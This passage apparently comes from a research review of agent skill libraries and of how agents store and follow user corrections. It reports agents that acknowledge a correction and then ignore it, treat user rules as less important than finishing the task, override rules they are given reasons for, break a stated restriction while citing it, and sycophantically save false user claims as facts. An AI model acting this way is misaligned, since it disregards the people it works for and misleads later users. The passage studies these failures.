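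The third is adaptation, when the agent can find only skills written for other purposes and has to extract what is useful. Removing the hand-picked skills from the library lowered Claude's score by only 1.7 points, but it lowered Kimi's by 13.7 and Qwen's by 7.0. Claude loaded a skill in just 16% of these runs. This setting can't show whether an agent failed to adapt a skill or the library had nothing worth adapting.

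In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) studied how models select skills. They used 5,400 problems, mostly in maths, logic, medicine and programming, and mixed the right skills into a library of 26,262. Models loaded skills about as often when the search had missed the right one as when it had found it, and about as often for problems they could already solve as for those they couldn't.

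Requiring the model to choose one skill worked better than letting it decide whether to load any. Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.8% with no skill, 48.5% when it could decide, 59.2% when it had to choose, and 64.4% when it was given the right skill. But the library had a right skill for every problem in this test. In an office with no skill for supplier invoices, an agent that had to choose might load the one for taxi receipts and send the invoice to Anna.

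Better search software can fix part of the retrieval problem, especially for tasks that combine several skills. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) tested whether the top ten results included every skill a request needed.

| Requests for which the search found every skill | One skill needed | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, general-purpose | 83.8% | 25.8% | 1.8% |
| The same model, trained on skill searches | 92.1% | 74.2% | 42.1% |

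The low figures for finding three skills matter because new workflows often combine familiar parts. A request to file a foreign hotel bill, update the travel budget and notify the project manager might need three skills, and a general-purpose search would almost never find all of them.

Even with better search, the agent may not finish more tasks. Kang and colleagues connected their trained search model to Claude Opus 4.6 and tested the agent on 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The success rate was 65.5% without skills and 65.8% with them, although the cost per attempt fell by about 10%.

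### Rewriting a skill for the task at hand

Liu and colleagues also tried refining the skills after the search. In the more successful version, the agent reads the task and all the skills it has found, attempts a solution, and judges what worked without seeing the grader's result. It then combines the useful parts into a new set of skills for that task. In one programming task, the agent had found a skill for splitting a neural network across processors and another for writing custom training operations. Without refinement, it loaded only the first and failed. The refined skill combined both, and the agent's program passed all the tests.

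| Success with skills as found → refined | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, hand-picked skills in the library | 40.1% → 48.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, hand-picked skills removed | 38.4% → 37.9% | 19.8% → 23.1% | 19.7% → 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 56.2% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude scored 57.7% without skills. Searching for skills added 3.7 points, and refining them added another 4.1. Nobody had picked skills for these tasks, so this is the study's most encouraging result for new tasks.

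Liu and colleagues argue that refinement builds on what the skills already contain but can't supply missing knowledge. To support this, they had GPT-5.4 rate, from 1 to 5, how well the skills covered each task. Average ratings were 3.83 or higher in the settings where refinement mostly helped, and 3.49 or lower where it did little. The explanation is plausible, particularly for a company's unwritten rules, which rewriting a skill can't reveal. But the ratings differ only modestly, and Kimi got worse in one of the settings with good coverage.

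Refining skills beforehand, without knowing the task, takes less work per task because many tasks can share the result. It raised Claude's score by about 2 points on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with the hand-picked skills in the library, but lowered it by 1 point when those skills were left out.

Some of the gain from refining a skill for a specific task may come from the trial attempt, since the main comparison does not include an agent that makes the same attempt without skills and then starts again. Readers also cannot compare success rates between studies. Claude's 65.5% after refinement here equals its score without any skills in Kang and colleagues' test, which used a similar set of tasks.

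Piao and colleagues went further and discarded each skill after use. Their system keeps only a general guide to writing skills, and the model writes a new skill for every task from the files and tools it can see. This beat the best of the other methods on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Self-written skills did poorly in SkillsBench, but Piao and colleagues had improved their guide through practice on similar tasks. Their agent also checked its output and could retry once, unlike the agents it was compared with, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the skills.

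### Skills for a different kind of task

Few experiments take a skill written for one kind of task and test it on another. *Skill Transfer* (2026) used workbook-editing tasks to adapt a spreadsheet skill for weaker models, then tested it on 250 questions about tables, which the agent had to answer in a spreadsheet cell. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2% with the adapted one. GPT-5.4-mini already scored 75.6% with the original skill and improved only to 77.6%. The two kinds of task share many operations, such as finding the right cell, so this experiment tests transfer only between fairly similar tasks.

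*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) swapped skill libraries between two sets of questions that required similar reasoning about different sources. The swapped libraries raised scores by 1.3 and 1.8 points over using no skills, about half the gain from each set's own library.

*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) provides a little evidence from newer models. It tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on robot tasks. A skill from another task saved both agents time but made only one of them more likely to succeed on the first attempt. Extra skills could also reduce first-attempt success. When GPT-5.6 Sol could choose up to three relevant skills instead of using one for the same task, its first-attempt success fell from 67.5% to 52.5%, though its average time also fell, from 39.9 to 35.9 minutes.

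SkillBuffBench should eventually provide a more direct comparison for current models, but the November 2026 version has no results yet. Dong and colleagues plan to test 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, with no skills, with skills picked by a person, and with a library the agent chooses from. They will run every model in the same four harnesses to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. The four tasks all come from materials science and biology.

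## Does an agent that remembers a user's correction obey it later?

A user can also teach an agent by correcting it, which takes far less effort than recording a demonstration or writing a skill. But an agent that remembers a correction doesn't always follow it. In a test based on real coding sessions, agents with the user's rules in their prompts still broke them almost half the time. Agents comply more often when software checks their work along the way, and probably also when they see each rule at the moment it applies. Most of the evidence comes from later tasks that resemble the corrected ones.

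### The life of one correction

Suppose an agent files a hotel receipt and sends the claim to Lee. The user replies, "Send it to Dana, not Lee." The correction has to pass through seven steps before it changes what the agent does next month.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software recognises the message as a correction | It treats the message as a request to forward one claim |
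| Decide whether it should last | The software works out whether the user means this claim or all later ones | Lee was only on holiday, but the agent sends Dana every later claim |
| Fix the scope | The software limits the rule to the right tasks | Dana approves travel, but the agent also sends her supplier invoices |
| Reconcile | The new rule replaces an older one, "send claims to Lee" | Both rules stay in memory |
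| Retrieve | The rule reaches the agent with the next receipt | A search for "taxi receipt" finds old taxi trips but no rule about approvers |
| Act | The agent selects Dana | The agent reads the rule, fills in a long form and picks Lee from a list of recent contacts |
| Check | Something notices a wrong recipient before the claim goes out | The check confirms only that the agent attached the receipt |

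Even the first step, recognizing a correction, can be tricky. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model when it finds none. The message about Dana contains none of those three words.

The agent also can't tell from the user's six words how long the change should last or which claims it covers. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their system on these decisions with 192 instructions, which expressed 24 behaviours in eight ways each. The system correctly discarded all 48 instructions meant for one task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It kept 113 of the 120 that should last, and 105 of the 120 became rules that preserved the intended behaviour, scope and trigger. But the researchers worded most of the instructions to make the duration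 and scope clear, which real users often don't do.

Zhou and colleagues tested reconciliation on 16 cases from real correction logs. The system chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but applied it to the right rule in only 13. At these rates, about 71% of corrections that revise an older rule would be stored correctly ($105/120 \times 13/16$). This is a rough estimate from small, separate tests, but it shows how errors accumulate before the agent starts its next task.

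*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a different safeguard. The system accepts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged, which keeps one confusing answer from overwriting a good rule. But the method assumes stable preferences. If Dana took over from Lee last week, the new rule would conflict with all the earlier claims, and the safeguard could reject it.

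Retrieval may be the weakest step in systems that search a memory. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked with four simulated users for 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about how the agent should help, such as whether to send reminders unprompted. Three systems that search for relevant memories supplied an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, while a plain file that the agent read in full did so in 60 of 111. In two cases that the researchers traced, all the systems had stored the preference, but the searches returned events from earlier sessions instead. A rule about approvers could be just as hard to find when an agent is handling a taxi receipt, because the rule and the receipt may share few words.

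### From stored feedback to agents

Storing corrections outside a model's weights is older than today's agents. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a growing memory of questions it had misunderstood, each with the user's clarification. For example, GPT-3 answered "What word is similar to good?" with a word that sounds like "good". The user explained that "similar to" meant similar in meaning, and the software added this explanation to later questions with similar wording. On questions about words, GPT-3's accuracy in identifying what the user wanted rose from 37% to 98%. The method helped less with ethical questions, where situations that involve the same principle can be worded very differently.

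*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs no explicit correction. It compared GPT-4's draft with the user's edited version, inferred a preference and reused it for similar documents. This reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Even in these simple writing tasks, it mattered which documents a preference was applied to. With two simpler methods that inferred one preference for all documents, summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all.

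Both studies relied mainly on simulated users and tested only the single answer the model wrote right after reading the feedback, whereas an agent may take dozens of actions between reading a rule and reaching the point where it applies.

### Having a correction is different from following it

Zhou and colleagues measured this problem using about two months of one user's work with coding agents. From 32 long transcripts, they extracted 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing. The user had expressed all 19 preferences more than once, but the prompts left them out. The researchers built the agents' memories from the other 123 cases.

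Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a standard memory system that retrieved up to five memories | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in the prompt | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during execution | 70.1% |

The agents still missed 45% of the checks when all the rules were in the prompt and retrieval couldn't fail. Removing irrelevant rules made no real difference, so they were probably not the main problem. Zhou and colleagues use the term "access–compliance gap" for when an agent has the correction in front of it but doesn't follow it in its final work.

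Mem0 can fail in both ways, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much each contributes:

$$c = q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0$$

Here $c$ is the share of checks passed with Mem0, $c_1$ the share passed with the rules in the prompt, $c_0$ the share passed without rules, and $q$ the share for which Mem0 supplied a usable preference. From the results, $q$ is $(42.5-31.6)/(55.0-31.6)$, or about 47%. Perfect retrieval would raise compliance from 42.5% to at most 55.0%. This assumes that a retrieved memory works as well as a rule written by hand, which may not be true.

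The 70.1% result is encouraging, but that condition both changed the form of the rules and added checks, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The figures also reflect only one person's preferences.

Zhou and colleagues saw agents acknowledge a correction, or even repeat it in their plans, and then fail to carry it out. Some agents treated the preference as less important than finishing the task. Other studies suggest further reasons:

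- **The agent moves on to other work.** In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that an agent followed a simple rule fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session. The decline was uneven and appeared in only two of three tasks. The length of the file containing the rule, from 25 to 500 lines, had no detectable effect.
- **The model has strong habits.** When Li and colleagues told agents exactly which preference applied, the agents almost always selected the right setting. But for the five hardest settings, their behaviour then matched the setting in only 60% of cases. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section with three reasons for its choice.
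- **The mistake itself is in the prompt.** *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to the probability of repetition. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of the failure nearly eliminated the effect. Stored corrections might work similarly, in which case "travel claims go to Dana" would be a safer memory than a transcript in which the agent sends one to Lee.

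The agents in Li and colleagues' test may have selected the right setting so reliably because they had to state their choice through a special tool when deciding. An ordinary expense program has no step where the agent must state which of the user's preferences it is about to apply.

Written project instructions show a similar gap outside the laboratory. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such instructions with 6,541 sets of code changes that agents made in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those agents followed consistently and those they never followed. Some of this split may be due to small numbers, since about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant set of changes, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. To the extent that the split is real, a user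 would gain more from finding the ignored rules and enforcing them another way than from repeating every rule.

### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

TellOnce is software that works alongside an existing agent without changing the model's weights. A language model checks each user message for a possible correction. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what words such as "it" refer to, then extracts the required behaviour, its scope, and any conditions or exceptions. It can add a rule, revise or replace an old one, or leave the memory alone, and it has to support each change with the user's exact words.

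If the rule's meaning is still ambiguous, the software leaves it inactive. If the rule is clear but the software can't reliably check it, the software gives it to the agent as guidance. Ordinary code can check a simple rule with no conditions, such as a word limit, while a language model checks rules that need interpretation.

If Dana approves only travel claims, her rule has a condition, so a language model would have to check it. The check might look like this:

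| Part of the check | Content |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The agent is about to submit a travel claim |
| Evidence needed | The type of claim and the selected approver |
| Satisfied | The approver is Dana |
| Violated | The approver is anyone else |
| Not applicable | The document is a supplier's invoice |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't include the approver |

Before activating a check, TellOnce writes three to nine test cases, including cases where the rule is followed, where it is broken and where it doesn't apply. A separate call to a language model labels the cases without seeing the expected answers and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. The software runs the check on every case. If any label or result is wrong, it revises the check, up to three times. A clear rule without a working check remains as guidance.

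In later tasks, TellOnce selects the relevant rules at the start of each user turn and shows them to the agent. It can run checks before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before the agent delivers its reply. A check can block an action or request a revision, up to three times per user message in the main tests. The agent can appeal a judgement once per reply. For the claim to Dana, only a check before the action would be in time.

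Many rules are hard to check. In a test with 31 rules, TellOnce correctly wrote no checks for 19 because the available evidence could not show whether an agent had followed them. It produced fully validated checks for eight of the other 12. Voria and colleagues found that at most 44% of the project instructions they extracted were explicit, practical and possible to verify from the files an agent produces. For example, the files don't show whether an agent followed an instruction to run a program that looks for errors.

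Software that monitors the agent's commands can check more. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned written project rules into checks that can block a forbidden command before it runs. On 300 software repair tasks, compliance was 88.3% with these checks, 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work instead. The rules came from project files, not user corrections, but the result is further evidence that checks during execution help.

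### What TellOnce changes on later tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested the whole process on two benchmarks. In ClawArena, an agent answers a long series of questions about a set of files that changes as the agent works. The MemoryArena tasks involve planning group trips. Three simulated users corrected the agents on 8 ClawArena scenarios and 30 trips. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and tested the agents on 16 other scenarios and 60 other trips, without further corrections.

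The table shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem is a memory system that links a user's profile to stored memories. "Rules as text" means the agent received the relevant rules TellOnce had learned, but without TellOnce's checks.

| | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
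| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in every comparison, but with it Luna still broke at least one preference on about 164 of ClawArena's 474 test questions, and Haiku did on more than two thirds.

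In five of the six comparisons, learning clear rules and selecting the relevant ones reduced violations more than the checks did. On MemoryArena, the checks reduced violations by at most a further 2.7 percentage points. On ClawArena, the further reduction was about 15 to 16 points, and for Haiku the checks helped slightly more than the rules alone. So checks help most when an agent has a good rule but doesn't follow it, and how often that happens depends on the model and the task.

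Task scores hardly changed with TellOnce. On ClawArena, Luna scored 77.2% with TellOnce and 77.4% without memory. In all six comparisons, TellOnce's score was within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. The benchmarks graded the tasks separately from the user's preferences, so an agent could follow those preferences more closely without raising its task score.

The researchers also tried feedback meant to improve the work itself. After Luna and Sol learned from 60 programming tasks, Luna's average score for its first attempt at new ones rose from 36.4 to 38.2, and Sol's rose from 37.0 to 38.6. After the simulated user gave more feedback during the new tasks, the gain was 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 for Sol.

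The simulated users are a significant limitation. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with how five researchers really behaved at 790 points in their work. It was good at predicting when a person would correct the agent, but when there was a correction, its feedback identified the person's actual preference only 67% of the time. A single model, GPT-6 Luna, also wrote the corrections, learned the rules, ran the model-based checks and scored the results. If it misunderstood a preference in the same way each time, the agent could pass the check and score well without satisfying a real user. TellOnce also used extra computation, and the researchers did not give the other methods the same amount.

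### Delivering a rule at the moment of decision

*Decision Context*, published in November 2026, focuses on when the agent sees a rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Forge Decision Context, learns from the user's corrections and the agent's own failed tool calls. A language model rewrites these as short, direct rules. For each rule, it looks for the point in the earlier run where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and that point becomes the trigger.

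The agent starts with the formatting rules and any rules whose trigger matches the request. Between tool calls, the software compares the run so far with the triggers of the remaining rules and adds any that match before the model chooses its next action. In the expense case, the rule about Dana could appear when the agent reaches the approver field, instead of many steps earlier.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested this with 71 scenarios in which the agent worked as a financial analyst or a customer support worker. The user's corrections were about one company, Acme, and the test was about another, Beta. The tools returned fixed results, so every system had the same information. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each scenario five times, and GPT-4 scored the answers against a list of requirements, with automatic checks for some of them.

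| Memory | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Mem0 | 12% |
| Zep, which stores facts in a graph | 15% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, adapted for the test | 34% |
| Memp, which stores step-by-step procedures | 49% |
| Search through past sessions | 55% |
| Forge Decision Context | 95% |

Average compliance was between 93% and 97% on five other models. The system added an average of 159 tokens to the prompt, compared with 1,705 for the search through past sessions.

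A further test also suggests that agents can have access to a correction without obeying it. On 54 of the scenarios, the researchers kept the whole earlier conversation in the prompt. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when they added the rules. Poor compliance doesn't explain the whole difference, because some of the failures involved lessons that the user had never stated and that came from failed tool calls.

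Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule did not improve compliance and slightly lowered it on some models. Vahdat and Vaezipoor suggest that a model given a reason evaluates it and sometimes overrides the rule.

The 95% result calls for some caution because the same team designed the system, the benchmark and the scoring, and adapted two of the competing methods. Ten scenarios tested learning from the agent's own tool use, which the simpler systems were not designed to do. Without those ten, the system's advantage over searching past sessions falls from 40 points to about 34, which is still large. The final version of the system raised compliance from 82% to 95%, but it introduced rewritten corrections, a way to resolve conflicts and timed delivery all at once, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed.

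The two systems address different causes of non-compliance:

| | TellOnce | Decision Context |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | User corrections | User corrections and failed tool calls |
| Shows the agent a rule | At the start of a user turn | At the start, or between tool calls when its trigger appears |
| If the agent breaks the rule | A check can block the action or request a revision | No check steps in, though the failure may provide a lesson for later |
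| Main weakness | Many rules have no reliable check | The agent can still ignore a well-timed rule |

Their scores aren't comparable because one measures questions with at least one violation and the other measures the share of requirements met. An agent could use both designs, with a reminder when it reaches the approver field and a check before it submits the claim. TellOnce can already select rules again before a particular action, but in the experiments it reused its initial selection to save computation.

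### Do corrections carry over to new workflows?

Both studies test corrections on new tasks, but neither clearly tests them on a new type of workflow. In *Decision Context*, moving from Acme to Beta mostly changes the values, like moving from one hotel receipt to another. Some scenarios add conditions and exceptions, and three test how far a rule should generalise. Forge Decision Context passed all three, but three scenarios are a very small sample, and the agent was still doing the same two jobs.

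Zhou and colleagues kept whole ClawArena scenarios and MemoryArena trips out of the learning phase, which is a stronger test than holding out later questions from the same scenario. But the learning and test tasks still came from the same benchmarks. All the MemoryArena tasks involved planning trips, and the researchers deliberately split the programming tasks so that the same groups of projects appeared in both phases. Some corrections in the coding logs, such as removing temporary files, also apply to almost any programming task. If an agent follows such a correction later, that shows it retained the rule, but not that it could work out what the rule means for a different workflow.

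The supplier's invoice requires that kind of reasoning. "Send it to Dana, not Lee" leaves unclear whether Dana approves all spending or only travel. An agent that obeyed this correction could still send the invoice to the wrong person, and a check with the wrong scope would block the right choice. Timed delivery wouldn't help either if any form with an approver field triggered it.

If the user added "because Dana handles travel", the software could set the right scope. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that reasons don't improve compliance, but their test attached the reasons to rules that the system had already written. A system could instead use the reason to decide where a rule applies and then give the agent only the instruction. Neither study tested this approach on a different type of workflow.

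## How can a stored correction make later work worse?

An agent that reliably follows stored corrections will also follow bad ones. A correction can do harm if it was false, if it has gone out of date, if the agent did not retain the limits on where it applies, or if the agent used a true correction on the wrong task. These faults are separate from failing to follow a sound correction, and from the errors that build up when a model keeps rewriting its own notes.

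| Fault | Expense case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The user insists that taxi rides under 50 dollars need no receipt, and the agent saves this as company policy | The finance department rejects the next claims |
| Lost scope | The user meant travel claims, but the agent's note reads "send claims to Dana" | A supplier's invoice goes to Dana |
| Out of date | Lee takes over travel claims again, but the note about Dana stays | A taxi claim goes to Dana |
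| True but misapplied | The note correctly reads "Dana approves travel claims" | The agent sends Dana a hotel's invoice for a meeting room |

A user who knows the company's rules can find the first three faults by reading the notes, but not the fourth, because in that case nothing is wrong with the note.

### False claims that become settled facts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of a good answer. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent saves a claim it accepted from the user and relies on it in a later conversation. In one of their tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is never the right answer to clutter and recommends a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user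 asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks with 16 models in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After a first conversation of five user messages, they wiped the history and started a new one with three neutral questions, so the claim could reach the new conversation only through the agent's saved notes. A separate model judged the answers on four measures, including whether they sided with the claim and whether they presented it as fact. The failure rate is the average of the four.

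An agent may side with a claim even if it saved nothing, so the researchers used runs without a saved claim as the baseline. The failure rate was 35.6% in those runs and 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim. Because the agents chose what to save, some of this gap could come from them saving claims they already found convincing. But the gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, and its direction was the same in all 32 combinations of model and agent. Saved claims also affected later questions in a different domain, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

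Newer models fail less often, but a saved claim still makes them fail much more often. For the latest models from four families, including GPT-6 Sol, the failure rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one.

In 38.8% of runs, agents saved a claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a stable fact about the user. OpenClaw saved 7% of claims that users worded as opinions but 77% of those worded as procedures. Users tend to word corrections as procedures, so a mistaken correction may be more likely to enter memory than a mistaken opinion.

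These tasks only partly resemble the case of a false rule about receipts. Half of them are social dilemmas from an online advice forum, where the top comment counts as the right answer, and many of the others involve personal preferences. The users were also stating their views, not correcting the agent's work.

### Why editing a note works better than taking back the claim

Mao and colleagues tested three ways to repair the damage, using one model, MiniMax-M3. In the first two, the user sent two messages about the correction before the later conversation began.

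| Failure rate on later questions in the same domain | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent is told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing probably worked better because the agents' memory carries the notes, but not the earlier discussion, into the later conversation. A retraction therefore helps only if it leads the agent to change its notes, whereas a request to edit the note calls for that change directly.

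Even so, about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes after two requests to edit them. The agents may have qualified the claims instead of removing them. A user who wants a false rule removed may therefore need to check the notes, if the product allows it.

Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but it would also make an agent doubt its correct notes. For example, an expense agent might then ask every month who approves travel. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful personalisation this would remove.

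A strong instruction against saving the claim cut the share of runs in which Hermes-Agent saved it from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. By a rough calculation from the reported rates, saving the claim less often explains only about two of the six percentage points by which failures fell. The instruction probably also made the agent less likely to accept the claim. A more general instruction against saving claims could also keep sound corrections out of memory.

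### Lost limits and outdated values

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember what a user agreed to, as opposed to what came up in conversation. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept all future invitations when the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees, agrees only for friends from a painting class, agrees and later changes her mind, or ignores the offer and asks an unrelated question. In a control version, the assistant never makes the offer. Months later, a colleague invites her for drinks.

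The researchers wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and spread them over histories of 18 sessions. They then audited the notes of two full personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two models.

| Agent and model | Ignored offers stored as confirmed | Old value kept after a change | Limits preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 97% | 27% | 73% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 86% | 47% | 59% |
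| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 98% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 100% | 1% | 4% |

The percentages for ignored offers and for limits cover only the offers that an agent stored. The agents stored 22% to 65% of the ignored offers, so about 19% to 63% of all ignored offers ended up in memory as confirmed information. These shares are lower than the percentages in the table but still high for something the user never accepted.

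Hermes preserved most limits but often kept an outdated value, while OpenJarvis lost nearly all the limits but almost never kept an outdated value. OpenJarvis may lose limits because it extracts facts one turn at a time and has no explicit way to record scope. If a user agreed that Dana should approve travel claims only, OpenJarvis would probably leave out "travel" when it stored the fact. If Lee later took the job back, Hermes would be more likely than OpenJarvis to still have Dana recorded as the approver.

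The audit is indirect evidence about corrections, because the assistant proposed each arrangement and the user only responded. A user's own instruction might be retained better. The evidence on limits and changes is more relevant, since in those cases the user stated the limit or the new arrangement.

Outdated values also affected what agents did. In a separate test with four models, agents that had the whole history in the prompt acted correctly on changed arrangements 74% of the time. Agents that instead used one of four standard memory systems did so between 40% (Mem0) and 59% (LangMem) of the time.

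### True notes on the wrong task

Preserving the limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect it. In another of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the assistant offers to turn on video for future calls, and the user replies, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." With this conversation in the prompt, all four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with Priya, the user's editor, without asking. DeepSeek-Flash referred to the restriction while breaking it.

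In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures systematically. Their method, U-Fuzz, adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software with many altered inputs. It starts with a question and a memory built from a long conversation, then changes one of them. The researchers call a wrong response a query-related failure if they changed the question and a memory-state failure if they changed the memory.

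| What changes | Alteration | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Reword it | Use the same memory and give the same answer |
| Question | Ask about something else in memory | Switch to the other memory |
| Question | Ask for something that memory lacks | Don't invent an answer |
| Memory | Replace a value | Use the new value |
| Memory | Delete a fact | Stop using it |
| Memory | Add an unrelated fact | Give the same answer |

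For example, an agent that knows the names of Melanie's pets should give them whether the user asks for "Melanie's pets' names" or "the names of Melanie's pets". In the expense case, a tester might replace "taxi receipt" with "cab receipt" and check that the agent still finds the rule about Dana. The tester might then use a supplier's invoice instead and check that the agent doesn't apply the rule.

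U-Fuzz confirms that each alteration is valid before running it, then runs the original and altered versions on separate copies of the memory. Alterations that lead to new memories being retrieved, or to a new retrieval order, become starting points for the next round. The search doesn't use information about which tests failed, so it can't simply repeat variations of one known failure.

In 8,000 runs on one set of conversations, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 distinct failures in Mem0, 54 in MemOS, 62 in Graphiti and 73 in A-Mem. Random alterations found between 13 and 22. In three of the systems, changing only the question exposed more failures than changing only the memory. In Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of linked facts, changing only the question exposed 40 failures and changing only the memory exposed 51.

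Dividing these counts by 8,000 would not give a failure rate, because U-Fuzz looks for unusual cases and counts each distinct failure once, however often it occurs. It also counts a failure when the search ranks an outdated value above the current one, even if the agent then answers correctly. The study shows that correct memories can fail in many ways, but not how often an ordinary user would notice. It tested answers to questions, not actions such as submitting a claim, and doesn't offer a fix.

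### Storing a condition with the fix

One remedy is to store the condition under which a correction holds. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database request for people aged at least 18. The agent writes "age > 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18. The paper's system, CounterMem, tries "age >= 18" on the same database, confirms that the result improves, and saves the fix with the condition that the request must include the boundary value. A later request for people "strictly above 18" looks almost the same, but applying the fix would make that query wrong.

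CounterMem works in four steps:

1. After a failed action, it tries up to four small edits from a copy of the original state.
2. An automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, scores each edit. The system can save an edit only if it beats the original action.
3. On a later task, the agent first drafts an action without memory. The software discards records whose conditions don't fit the task and retrieves up to three of the rest.
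4. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one record or none. If it picks none, the agent goes ahead with its draft.

The prompt for writing conditions requires each condition to be something that the system can check on a new task and that could be false for a similar-looking task. For the correction about approvers, "the claim is for travel" would qualify, but "the user wants the right approver" would not.

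Pu and colleagues tested CounterMem on tasks that resembled an earlier one but for which the old correction was wrong. Using a stored record did harm 11.8% of the time with CounterMem, compared with 27.6% for ReasoningBank, a system that stores general strategies. When the researchers removed the conditions from CounterMem's records, its rate rose to 34.2%. On ordinary tasks, removing them raised the rate only from 4.2% to 6.1%, so conditions matter most when a new task looks misleadingly familiar. The test favors CounterMem, because the researchers kept only tasks for which CounterMem's own check had confirmed that the stored condition was false.

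In a further experiment, the agent received tested corrections that were assigned to the wrong decisions. Averaged over four kinds of task, gpt-oss-120b in a basic agent loop scored 18.5 points higher with correctly matched corrections than without memory, but 1.1 points lower than without memory when the corrections were shuffled. Every correction had worked on its original task, so checking that a correction is true isn't enough to make it safe to reuse.

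Even the full system sometimes made results worse. On 120 tasks that involved writing provably correct programs, memory turned 17 failures into successes but also turned 11 successes into failures. The researchers didn't compare the trained network with a simpler rule for choosing a record, so it's unclear how much learning when to skip memory helps.

The main obstacle in an office is the need for an automatic checker. A database can show whether a query returned the right people, but an expense program may accept either Dana or Lee as approver even when only one is right. The user would have to confirm the fix and when it applies. CounterMem's records can also become outdated, and its reported savings in computation exclude the computation used to train the network.

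### Separate rules for saving and using

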